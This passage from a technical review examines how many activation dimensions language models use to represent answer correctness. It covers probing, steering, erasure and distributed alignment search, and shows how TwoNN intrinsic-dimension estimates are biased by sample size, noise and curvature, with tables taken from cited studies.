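The decline could also come from having few labels. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* shows that with at least twice as many coordinates as samples, partial least squares perfectly separates random points with random labels. Cho and colleagues test on new questions, so this spurious separation doesn't inflate their AUCs. But the later directions can still fit noise in the training set, which lowers the AUC on new questions. With more labels, the method could estimate those directions better, and the AUC might peak at a higher number of directions.

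The exact peak isn't very stable either. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, AUC peaked at 5 directions in the main experiment and at 12 in a second one. In that second experiment, the peak was at 3 for SciQ (science questions), 5 for FEVER (fact-checking) and 2 for CommonsenseQA. The AUC is often nearly flat around the peak. In the main experiment, Qwen2-7B had an AUC of 0.892 with 3 directions, 0.896 with 5 and 0.890 with 8, and these differences are smaller than the standard deviation between test folds, which was 0.010 to 0.015. The results give good support for the claim that a few directions are enough with this many labels, but not for a precise dimension.

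### A shift between two averages

The more robust result is that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their average activation. Cho and colleagues classified each answer by whether its activation was closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones. In an eight-dimensional subspace, this method matched a trained probe to within 0.02 AUC in nine models. Without the subspace, it still reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91 if every coordinate was first scaled to the same variance. Without that scaling, the AUC for GPT-2 was 0.47.

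If each class consisted of several separate clusters, one average per class would be a poor summary. In Qwen2-7B, using two averages per class instead of one lowered the AUC by 0.024, and using three lowered it by 0.013. This suggests that each class forms one cluster, though the differences are smaller than the variation between test folds, about 0.04. Estimating the averages also takes few labelled answers. With 25, the method reached an AUC of 0.69 on GPT-2, compared with 0.78 with 200.

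This result helps explain why the label-free estimates did so badly, since nearest-neighbour distances within a class don't depend on how far away the other class is.

### Why steering and erasure give no count

Partial least squares and averages show only that someone can read correctness from the activations. To test whether the model uses a direction, Cho and colleagues steered six models along a learned direction w, at various strengths α, while the models generated answers to 617 TruthfulQA questions. In Qwen2-7B, the share of wrong answers was 9.1 percentage points lower at α = +5 (about 0.52) than at α = −5 (about 0.61). Steering along a random direction or one perpendicular to w changed the share by less than 1 point. In the other five models, the effect of steering along w ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The weakest case, Gemma-2-2B, isn't very convincing, because steering along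 the perpendicular direction had a larger effect there (4.5 points), with the opposite sign.

Steering can show that a direction affects the output, but not how many directions do. Pushing along one direction could change a model's answers whether the model used eight directions for correctness or only that one.

In erasure, researchers remove a direction from the activations and check whether a classifier can still detect the concept. Cho and colleagues used RLACE, which learns which direction to remove. The classifier's AUC fell to chance, between 0.48 and 0.51, in all five models they tested.

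Removing one direction is always enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting a label with two values, so doing this for correctness does not show that correctness is one-dimensional. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same average activation. Two averages differ by a single vector, so one well-chosen projection makes them equal. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) derives this consequence for two-class concepts. With c classes, removing at most c − 1 directions is enough, and this limit depends on the number of classes, not on the model.

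Which direction we remove matters, as the earlier example with coordinates s + n and n shows. Removing the first coordinate, where the averages differ, leaves only noise. If we remove the best probe's direction, (1, −1), the activations still vary along (1, 1), where a classifier can read s + 2n and reach an AUC of 0.64.

Iterative nullspace projection works in this second way. It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats. After 32 rounds, the AUC was still 0.58 in GPT-2 and between 0.72 and 0.75 in the three larger models. Cho and colleagues note that the first removal had the largest effect, which is consistent with a low-dimensional signal but also with a one-dimensional one. Even if five directions are enough to detect correctness, the remaining signal means that others also contain information about it. Shah and colleagues found the same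 kind of redundancy in their probes for harm.

### Swapping directions between inputs

Distributed alignment search does let researchers count dimensions, because they choose how many directions to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with inputs of 1 for true and 0 for false. Two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the neurons' sum is above 1.8.

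For the input (0, 1), the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94, and the answer is "false". For (1, 1), they have the values 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true". If we try to change only p in the first input from false to true by copying the first neuron's value from the second input, the neurons sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false". But if we undo the rotation first, each coordinate corresponds to one input variable. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the second input and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true". The network therefore has a separate variable for p, but it is spread over both neurons.

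In a large model nobody knows the right rotation, so the method learns it. Let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap replaces the part of activation h along these directions with the corresponding part of another activation h′:

$$\hat h = h + R R^\top (h' - h)$$

The rest of the network then runs on $\hat h$. Training adjusts R, but not the network, until the output matches what it should be if the concept had the other input's value. Standard distributed alignment search fixes k in advance, so finding the smallest sufficient k takes several runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that learns k during training.

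Cho and colleagues ran the series for five models, with k from 1 to 32:

| Model | k = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.784 | 0.783 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
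| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.894 |

The peaks are at 1 to 5 directions, and Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five carry the causal effect. But the table supports little more than the claim that very few do, because one direction comes within about 0.01 of the peak in every model, and GPT-2's values fall, rise and fall again as k increases. These figures also come from a single random seed.

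A more serious problem is that the language model doesn't run after the swap. Cho and colleagues applied the method to saved activations, and the swap had to flip the prediction of a classifier trained on those activations. The count is therefore the number of directions the classifier needs. This doesn't justify calling it the model's causal dimension, because the classifier could use a direction that the model doesn't. Their steering experiment does change the model's answers, but it can't be used to count dimensions.

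*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a count of dimensions based on the model's choices. In the task, a model chooses between values that belong to different "mental spaces", meaning contexts with their own facts. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping activations along the difference between class means flipped 58.3% of choices, no more than swapping along a random direction did. Swapping along one learned direction flipped 88.3%, two flipped 96.7% and four flipped all of them. This is much better evidence for a small causal dimension. It also shows that the difference between class means can be useless for changing what the model does.

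Swapping also works for concepts with many values. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) covers 34 relations, such as country to capital. It selects the smallest subspace that accounts for 98% of the squared covariance with the labels. Restoring the correct values in this subspace repaired most of the damage from corrupted prompts, and swapping the values between prompts for different relations moved predictions towards the other relation. Because the labels select the subspace and the interventions test it, this method avoids training a rotation until it produces the desired output.

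### Directions the model does not normally use

A rotation trained to change the output may succeed through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x. The network has three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

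For the inputs 1 and 5, swapping the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the first input's hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the swap works perfectly even though the third unit is unchanged. The inputs differ in the first unit, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and they searched for a direction that encodes the order of the names. In one feed-forward block, swapping the activation along a learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the block's whole activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction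 fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The reduction from a direction in the residual stream fell much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider such directions real facts about the network. They show that the test also fails the direction Makelov and colleagues regard as obviously correct. With inputs 1 and 5, swapping the third unit gives 5, but swapping only the part that the output weights act on gives 1.8. They also point out that the feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. These are good objections to the test, but counting dimensions still has a problem, because k directions may be enough to control the output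 without being the k directions the model normally uses.

Swapping can also produce activations that would never occur naturally. If activations lie within a circle, combining the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another can give a point up to 1.41 times the radius from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found unnatural activations with distributed alignment search and with swaps along mean differences. They consider these activations harmless when the change doesn't affect later layers, but misleading when it activates pathways that are otherwise inactive. A dimension count from interventions is therefore more convincing if the altered activations stay close to natural ones.

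### The same count, different directions

Cho and colleagues tested whether the low-dimensional subspace for correctness is the same in every dataset. They first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and applied them to SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. They then trained on several datasets together and tested on one they had left out. The table gives the average AUC over the three datasets for five of the eight models.

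| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on the others | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Across all eight models, the probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66. New probes in eight dimensions worked on each dataset separately, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.96, so a missing signal didn't cause the failure. Two datasets can therefore have similar dimensions without having similar directions.

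HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers, is the most extreme case. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on it, while probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.99. The two probe directions were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. But probes on GPT-2's activations also reached 0.98 on HaluEval, compared with only 0.58 on SciQ. A weak model's activations probably wouldn't separate correct from incorrect answers that well, so the HaluEval probes may be detecting a difference in how the answers are written.

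Joint training raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models but barely helped the three GPT-2 models. Cho and colleagues think that training on several datasets forces the probe to find a direction that works for all of them. The improvement suggests that the instruction-tuned models have some signal common to the datasets, which a probe trained on one dataset tends to miss. It doesn't show that the models use one shared direction, though there is other evidence on that question. The GPT-2 models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so it's unclear which difference matters.

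The probes also did worse on answers a model had produced itself. For Qwen2-7B on CommonsenseQA, the AUC was 0.957 with ready-made answers and 0.688 with the model's own choices. The causal tests are narrower still, because Cho and colleagues steered the model and counted causal dimensions on TruthfulQA and did not test whether the same directions change a model's answers to other kinds of question.

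## How much the estimate depends on the number of samples

An estimate can be low because the activations vary in few directions, or because there are too few activations for the estimator to detect all the directions in which they vary. Cho and colleagues' estimate of 8 to 12, for example, came from a dataset of 817 questions, and many other estimates in this field come from 500 to 10,000 points. Whether these samples are large enough depends on the true dimension, because a high-dimensional cloud needs far more points than a low-dimensional one before a point's nearest neighbours are close to it.

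### How slowly neighbours move closer

Suppose a cloud has N points and a local density ρ. The expected number of points within distance r of a given point is about $N\rho\omega r^d$, where ω is again the volume of a ball of radius 1. The nearest neighbour typically lies where this number reaches 1, which gives

$$r_N \approx \left(\frac{1}{N\rho\omega}\right)^{1/d} \propto N^{-1/d}$$

Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour therefore takes $2^d$ times as many points. The last column of the table uses the same formula to give the typical distance from the centre of a ball to the nearest of 5,000 points spread evenly through it, as a share of the ball's radius.

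| Dimension | Increase in N that halves the spacing | Distance to the nearest of 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.43 |
| 20 | About a million times | 0.65 |
| 50 | About $10^{15}$ times | 0.84 |

In a 20-dimensional cloud, increasing the sample from 10,000 activations to 100,000 would shrink the spacing between neighboring points by only about 11%. Halving the spacing would take about 10 billion activations.

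In 20 dimensions, TwoNN's assumptions of flatness and constant density therefore have to hold over about two-thirds of the ball's radius. Most points in such a ball are also close to its surface, since 88% of the volume lies in the outermost tenth of the radius. The neighbourhood of a typical point extends past the surface, where there are no points, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than in an unbounded 20-dimensional cloud. This makes the estimate too low.

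### Tests on clouds of known dimension

Schulte and Rügamer measured this bias in a simulation. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, repeated this 20 times for each dimension, and ran TwoNN and the MLE with 20 neighbours. Both estimates were too low, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove it. When the true dimension was fixed at 50, the estimates stayed about equally low however many coordinates the space had. Having 4,096 coordinates therefore does not in itself make the estimate for an activation too low.

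Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on 18 shapes, with 100 random samples of each. The table shows TwoNN's average estimates for balls in which they sampled points either evenly or from a skewed distribution.

| True dimension | Even, 500 points | Even, 2,000 points | Skewed, 500 points | Skewed, 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.64 | 4.76 | 5.01 | 5.05 |
| 10 | 8.79 | 8.96 | 6.00 | 6.58 |
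| 20 | 15.53 | 16.17 | 5.99 | 6.48 |

At 5 dimensions, the estimates are good even with 500 points. At 20 dimensions with even sampling, they are about 20% too low, and using four times as many points barely improves them. The skewed clouds are a bigger concern, because TwoNN gave nearly the same estimate for 10 dimensions as for 20. Skewed sampling makes the density change over short distances, and it may also make some directions vary too little to affect the distances between neighbours.

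An evenly filled 20-dimensional ball gives an estimate of about 16 with only 500 points, so an estimate of 12 from 10,000 activations almost certainly doesn't come from a cloud spread evenly over 20 or more dimensions. If the activations filled a ball evenly, an estimate of 12 would correspond to a true dimension of about 14. But activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their true dimension could be far higher.

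### How the estimate approaches its limit

If TwoNN's assumptions held exactly, its average estimate would barely depend on the number of samples, N. The line fit would still add a small bias. Riccardo Capelli, in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, puts this bias at −1.45/N of the true value in an older release of one widely used package and +1.83/N in the current release. That is under 2% with 100 points and under 0.02% with 10,000.

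The larger error comes from density and curvature, and Capelli derives how it shrinks as N grows. Let P(x, r) again be the probability that a random point falls within r of x. For noiseless data on a smooth shape,

$$P(x, r) = \rho(x)\,\omega r^d \left(1 + c\,r^2 + \dots\right)$$

where c depends on how the density and the shape change around x. There is no term proportional to r. If the density rises steadily in one direction from x, it falls steadily in the opposite direction, and the two effects cancel over the whole ball.

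The dimension at distance r is the slope of log P against log r. For small r, the logarithm of the bracket is about $c\,r^2$, so the slope is

$$\frac{d \log P}{d \log r} = d + 2c\,r^2 + \dots$$

TwoNN works at the typical neighbour distance, which is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. Substituting this for r and averaging over all the points gives

$$\mathrm{ID}(N) = d + C N^{-2/d} + C' N^{-4/d} + \dots$$

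The constants can be positive or negative, so the theory doesn't say whether the estimate will be too high or too low. Near an edge, part of the ball is empty and the cancellation fails, which adds a correction that shrinks even more slowly, as $N^{-1/d}$. (Noise adds another term, which grows with N.)

In low dimensions, the corrections quickly become small as the number of samples grows. For a noiseless five-dimensional cube, Capelli's estimates rose from 4.23 with 100 points to 4.85 with 100,000. In 24 dimensions, the leading correction is proportional to $N^{-1/12}$, so 2,000 times as much data only roughly halves it.

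### A molecule with 24 dimensions

Capelli tested the formula on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with ten atoms other than hydrogen. The 45 distances between pairs of these atoms describe its shape. Ten atoms have 30 coordinates, but moving or rotating the whole molecule leaves the distances unchanged, which removes six dimensions and leaves 24 for the shape. Capelli ran ten long simulations of the molecule's motion and applied TwoNN to samples of different sizes.

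| Number of configurations | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 13.1 |
| 100,000 | 15.1 |
| 200,000 | 15.6 |

The estimate doubled over this range without levelling off. At 10,000 points, a common sample size in work on language models, it was just over half the true value.

Capelli then fitted the formula to the estimates and extrapolated to an unlimited number of points. The limit was 24.8 with one correction term, 23.5 with two and 25.3 with three, all within 6% of the right answer. This accuracy is impressive, given that no measured value was above 16, and somewhat surprising, because the formula is meant for small corrections and the one-term fit has a correction of −17 at N = 100.

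The errors reported by the fits are less reliable than the limits. The one-term fit gives an uncertainty of ±0.02 but misses the true value by 0.8, and the three-term limit is higher than the data allow. Capelli therefore uses the spread between the three fits as the measure of uncertainty. Collecting more data wouldn't be a realistic alternative because, according to the one-term fit, TwoNN would need more than 2 trillion configurations to come within 10% of its limit.

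Nobody knows the true dimension of activations, so the extrapolation can't be checked the same way on them. Their distribution may also be much less smooth than that of a molecule at a fixed temperature. The extrapolation is worth trying on activations, but its success on one molecule is weak evidence that it would give the right answer.

Capelli's fitted curve gives an estimated dimension of about 10.7 at 1,000 points and 13.1 at 10,000 for the same molecule. A researcher who compared 1,000 harmful prompts with 10,000 ordinary ones could easily find a lower dimension for the harmful prompts just because there were fewer of them. Capelli concludes that two estimates are comparable only if they use the same number of points.

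Using the same number of samples, N, for each estimate is a necessary precaution, but it doesn't make the comparison fair by itself. In Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's tests, skewed balls of 10 and 20 dimensions had almost the same estimate at the same N.

### Linear counts need fewer points

The participation ratio also has a finite-sample bias, but this bias is much easier to deal with. Suppose that P activations have been centred and all have length 1. Their participation ratio is then 1 divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs of activations, where similarity means the cosine of the angle between them. The usual calculation includes the pairing of each activation with itself. These self-pairs always have a similarity of 1, and they make up a share 1/P of all pairs. If γ is the true participation ratio, different activations have an average squared similarity of 1/γ, so

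$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Chun and colleagues derive a more general formula with another term, 1/Q, for studies that record only Q of many neurons. Researchers can read every coordinate of a language model's activations, so only the number of inputs matters. For a true participation ratio of 200, the formula gives an estimate of 40 with 50 inputs, 143 with 500 and 196 with 10,000. A sample several times larger than the dimension is enough, whereas nearest-neighbour estimators may need a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension.

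Chun and colleagues also correct the bias directly. They rewrite the participation ratio as a ratio of two averages and leave out every term in which the same input or neuron appears twice. They tested the correction on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the last token of each sentence. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected values were far too low but still showed the overall rise and fall across layers. The corrected values also showed finer differences between layers that the bias had hidden.

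This is good evidence that a biased measure can sometimes preserve a layer profile, but it doesn't show that TwoNN does, because the two biases have different causes. Chun and colleagues describe TwoNN as invariant to sample size. That is nearly true when its assumptions hold, but Capelli's estimates for a real molecule doubled as the sample size changed.

With 10,000 activations, this bias is therefore minor for a participation ratio in the hundreds but serious for a nearest-neighbour estimate of 20. Using the participation ratio instead doesn't solve the problem, because it counts linear dimensions rather than measuring intrinsic dimension.

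### Why the theory looks more optimistic

Statistical theory seems to contradict the results for nearest-neighbour estimators. Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2016), in *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold*, study the probability that the best possible method chooses the wrong whole number as the dimension, in the worst case among well-behaved shapes:

$$R_n = \inf_{\hat d}\; \sup_{P}\; \Pr\left(\hat d \ne d(P)\right)$$

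Here n is the number of points, P is the distribution they come from, and d(P) is its dimension. When there are only two candidates, $d_1 < d_2$, they prove that the error probability is at most on the order of

$$n^{-(d_2/d_1 - 1 - \epsilon)\,n}$$

for any small positive ε. If we ignore ε and the constants, the bound for telling 10 dimensions from 20 with 100 points is about $10^{-200}$. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux summarise the result by saying that the problem becomes exponentially easier as the sample grows. In their own experiments, however, quadrupling the sample only moved TwoNN from 15.53 to 16.17 on the 20-dimensional ball.

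Both results can be correct because they concern different methods. Kim and colleagues' proof uses the length of the shortest route through all the points. A route through n points has about n steps, each typically proportional in length to $n^{-1/d}$, so the total length grows roughly as $n^{1-1/d}$. On a curve the length stays bounded, while on a surface it grows as the square root of n. This method uses the whole sample and relies on known limits on the shape's curvature and density, whereas TwoNN uses only two distances per point and assumes no such limits.

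The constants also matter a great deal. When the dimension could be any whole number up to the number of coordinates m, the upper bound has the form

$$C^n\, n^{-n/(m-1)}$$

with a further factor for strongly curved shapes. This is below 1, and so says something about the error, only if n is greater than $C^{m-1}$. The value of C depends on the shapes allowed. If it were 2, the bound would need about a million points for 21 coordinates and more than $10^{1232}$ for 4,096. Error does fall extremely fast once the sample is large enough, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for 10,000 activations.

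The theorem doesn't rule out a method that needs many fewer points than TwoNN, because Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error that is far below the upper one. Their analysis assumes that the points lie exactly on the shape, and they note that error falls more slowly under a model with noise. Schulte and Rügamer show that the TwoNN and MLE estimates converge to the true dimension on a smooth shape as N grows without limit, but this result doesn't establish how close the estimates are at a given N.

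### The search for a climate attractor

Researchers met a similar problem in the 1980s, when they looked for chaos in short time series. The states of some systems settle onto a set called an attractor, and if its dimension is low, a few variables may govern the system. Nicolis and Nicolis (1984) applied this idea to the climate of the past million years, using isotope measurements from deep-sea cores. They argued that key properties of the climate can be determined from such a record alone and reported a low-dimensional attractor.

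They used a method that Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia had published the year before. The method turns the series into a cloud of points, for instance by using several successive values as coordinates, and calculates the share of pairs that are closer together than ε. If this share grows as $\epsilon^D$, D is the correlation dimension. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) describes the method as more efficient and robust than counting how many small boxes the points occupy. The result depends on the range of ε used to measure the growth.

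In 1986 Grassberger himself objected to the climate result, mainly because the record contained too few data points. Critics later added that the sample dates were uncertain and that the climate's behaviour had changed over the period. A later analysis of four marine isotope records found no sign that fewer than five variables were responsible.

Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle turned the concern about short records into a formula. A cloud of N points has about $N^2/2$ pairs. If the largest distance is E, about $(N^2/2)(\epsilon/E)^D$ pairs are closer than ε. To measure the growth over a tenfold range of distances, one needs at least one pair closer than E/10, so $N^2/2$ must be at least $10^D$. Taking logarithms and dropping a small constant gives

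$$D \le 2 \log_{10} N$$

The correlation dimension estimated from 1,000 points has an upper limit of about 6. For 10,000 points the limit is 8, according to *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021). An estimate near 6 from 1,000 points could therefore come from a system with 6 variables or with 600. *Qualitative dynamics of wavepackets in turbulent jets* (2016) makes the same point about fluid flows, that we can't conclude an estimate near the limit is the true dimension.

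This limit does not apply to TwoNN estimates, including those for activations. With 500 points the limit is 5.4, but TwoNN gave 15.53 for the evenly filled 20-dimensional ball. The limit is derived for growth measured over a tenfold range of distances. Over a twofold range, the same argument would allow a dimension of about 20 with 1,000 points. TwoNN compares two distances that often differ by a few percent, and its formula has no upper limit. A single point whose two nearest neighbours have a distance ratio of 1.001 gives an estimate of about 1,000.

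An estimate below the limit can also be wrong. The limit for 2,000 points is 6.6, and TwoNN gave an estimate of 6.48 for the skewed 20-dimensional ball. Grassberger's objection therefore applies to activations, even though the specific limit of $2\log_{10} N$ does not.

### How to test a particular estimate

Researchers can check whether the sample size limits an estimate by repeating it with fewer points. For example, they could draw several random subsets each of 625, 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 points from 10,000 activations, run the same estimator on every subset, and plot the average estimate against sample size. If the estimate is still rising at 10,000, it hasn't converged. Schulte and Rügamer note that many papers describe their estimates as lower bounds on the true dimension, and a rising curve fits that description as long as noise isn't causing the rise.

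Researchers should remove near-duplicate passages before drawing subsets, because the duplicates put some neighbours artificially close together. Removing passages at random also leaves fewer for each final word, which can switch an estimate from Osman and colleagues' local regime to the global one. Researchers can avoid the switch by removing all the passages for some final words and keeping the number per remaining word constant.

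A badly biased estimate can look stable across sample sizes, so a flat curve doesn't establish that the dimension is low. In 20 dimensions, a tenfold increase in sample size shrinks the distances between neighbours by only 11%. Researchers also need to run the same estimator on synthetic clouds of known dimension, with the same number of points, to see which true dimensions could produce their estimate.

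The shape of these clouds matters. Like Huang and colleagues' method, DANCo, one of the estimators Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested, has a comparison of this kind built in. DANCo uses evenly filled balls for it. With 500 and 2,000 points, it gave 20.0 both times on evenly filled 20-dimensional balls, but 6.6 and 7.0 on the skewed ones, hardly better than TwoNN.

A more demanding comparison would use clouds as uneven as the activations. Researchers could draw points from a normal distribution with the activations' variances along their first m principal components and no variance along the rest, so that the true dimension is exactly m. Suppose the activations give an estimate of 12. If clouds with m = 15 match it at every sample size and clouds with m = 100 give much higher values, the low estimate probably isn't due to a shortage of points. If both kinds of cloud give about 12, researchers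 can't use the estimate to distinguish 15 dimensions from 100.

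## How noise and curvature change the estimate

A larger sample brings neighbours closer together, which reduces the errors from curvature and uneven density but increases the errors from noise. If random noise has moved every point slightly off a surface, very close neighbours differ mostly because of the noise, and the estimate rises towards the number of coordinates. An estimator therefore needs neighbours that are far apart compared with the noise but close together compared with the bends in the surface, and in some point clouds no distance meets both conditions.

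### How small errors add up over 4,096 coordinates

Capelli works out the effect of noise on points from a smooth d-dimensional shape in D coordinates. Suppose every coordinate of every point gets independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. If two points were originally a distance r apart, their new distance $\tilde r$ satisfies

$$\tilde r^2 \approx r^2 + 2Ds^2$$

Noise with variance $s^2$ in each coordinate adds an average of $2s^2$ per coordinate to the squared distance between two points, because each point has its own noise. When there are many coordinates, the total added is nearly the same for every pair. The nearest neighbour is still the nearest, but the ratios between distances move closer to 1, which raises the estimate.

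The dimension at a given distance is the slope of log P against the logarithm of the distance. Noise changes the distances but not the number of neighbours, so it multiplies the slope by $\tilde r^2 / r^2$:

$$d_{\text{eff}} \approx d\left(1 + \frac{2Ds^2}{r^2}\right)$$

For a two-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 coordinates, with s = 0.001 and neighbours at r = 0.1, the noise in any one coordinate is only a hundredth of the neighbour distance. But $2Ds^2$ is about 0.0082, not much less than the $r^2$ of 0.01, so the estimate is 2 × 1.82, or about 3.6. Noise alone would put two copies of the same point about 0.09 apart. If only 100 coordinates had this noise, the estimate would be 2.04. Schulte and Rügamer found that extra coordinates made no difference to their estimates on simulated data, but their data had no noise in those coordinates.

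Collecting more data makes this worse because r gets smaller while s stays the same. On a surface, four times as many points halve the neighbour distance:

| Sample size relative to the example | r | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| One quarter | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Same | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Four times | 0.05 | 8.6 |

The noise correction grows as $N^{2/d}$. Ten times as much data makes the correction ten times as large for a surface ($d = 2$), but only 1.6 times as large for a ten-dimensional shape ($d = 10$). The formula fails once $r$ is close to $s$, or once $r^2$ is close to the pair-to-pair variation in the noise term. By then, noise is changing which points are neighbours, and with enough data the estimate approaches $D$.

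### Tests on noisy shapes

Capelli tested this on a five-dimensional unit cube in 100 coordinates. The last two columns give the dimensions Capelli extrapolated from estimates at many sample sizes. One extrapolation used only the noiseless correction from the previous section, adjusted for the cube's edges, and the other added the noise term.

| Noise s | Estimate, 100 points | Estimate, 100,000 points | Extrapolated, no noise term | Extrapolated, with noise term |
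|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.23 | 4.85 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.002 | 4.42 | 5.67 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.005 | 4.62 | 9.54 | 40 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 5.33 | 19.26 | No answer | 5.9 |

At the two highest noise levels, 100 points gave a much better estimate than 100,000. The extrapolation without a noise term, which worked well for the molecule, gave 40 dimensions for a five-dimensional cube, so it would be risky to use on activations. Adding the noise term recovered the right dimension at the two lower noise levels. At s = 0.01 it gave 5.9, but the curve fit the estimates badly, which is at least a useful sign that the result may be unreliable. Capelli's explanation is that no distance in the sampled range was both well above the noise and small enough for the geometric errors to be minor.

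Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate of their 18 shapes. These are the average TwoNN estimates for three of them:

| Shape | No noise, 500 points | No noise, 2,000 points | Noise, 500 points | Noise, 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, dimension 1 in 3 coordinates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.77 | 3.01 |
| Ball, dimension 5 in 10 coordinates | 4.64 | 4.76 | 7.52 | 8.25 |
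| Ball, dimension 20 in 40 coordinates | 15.53 | 16.17 | 21.03 | 22.81 |

The estimate of 21.03 for the noisy 20-dimensional ball is close to 20 because two errors nearly cancel. Having too few points lowers the estimate, and noise raises it. With 2,000 points, the first error is smaller and the second larger, so the estimate overshoots. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call the apparent improvement an artefact. Denti and colleagues give an example like the helix, a noisy spiral of 5,000 points in three coordinates. One variable generates the spiral, but the TwoNN estimate is 2.99.

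*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) reports a much larger error. Adly investigated whether networks with a built-in rotational symmetry need less training data, and also estimated the intrinsic dimension of what the networks had learned. To check the estimators, Adly ran them on spheres of dimension 1 to 8 in 32 coordinates, with 500 points and noise of 0.05, settings chosen to match the activation measurements. TwoNN's estimates were between about 2 and 18 times too high. For a circle, which has dimension 1, the estimate was 18.7. The participation ratio also failed, because it is a linear measure and missed the curved structure. The average error was above the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly marked all the intrinsic dimension measurements as unreliable and drew no conclusions from them.

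Adly attributes the failure to the small sample, curvature at the distance between neighbours, and the large number of coordinates relative to the dimension. Noise is probably the main cause. With 500 points on a circle of radius 1, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.006 away, but this much noise puts two copies of the same point 0.4 apart. A larger sample would therefore have pushed the estimate towards 32 instead of correcting it.

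### What goes wrong with wider neighbourhoods

If noise distorts short distances, one remedy is to use more distant neighbours, as Denti and colleagues recommend for noisy data. But this requires the wider region to be nearly flat and even in density.

Curvature can make the estimate too high or too low. A circle bends back towards its starting point, so a ball centred on the circle contains slightly more of it than it would of a straight line, and the estimate is too high. On an ordinary two-dimensional sphere, the area within a straight-line distance r of a point is exactly $\pi r^2$, as on a flat sheet, so curvature has no effect. On higher-dimensional spheres, curvature makes the estimate too low. When r equals the radius of the circle or sphere, the local dimension would be 1.1 for a circle, 2 for an ordinary sphere and 4.4 for a five-dimensional sphere.

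The error is larger when a shape folds back on itself. A wide ball around a point on a rolled-up sheet also contains points from the next layer. MADA, one of the estimators in Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's survey, compares the distances to a point's K-th and (K/2)-th nearest neighbours. It estimated the dimension of a rolled-up sheet as 2.96 with 500 points and 1.99 with 2,000, when the neighbourhoods were small enough to stay within one layer. TwoNN gave 1.97 at both sample sizes.

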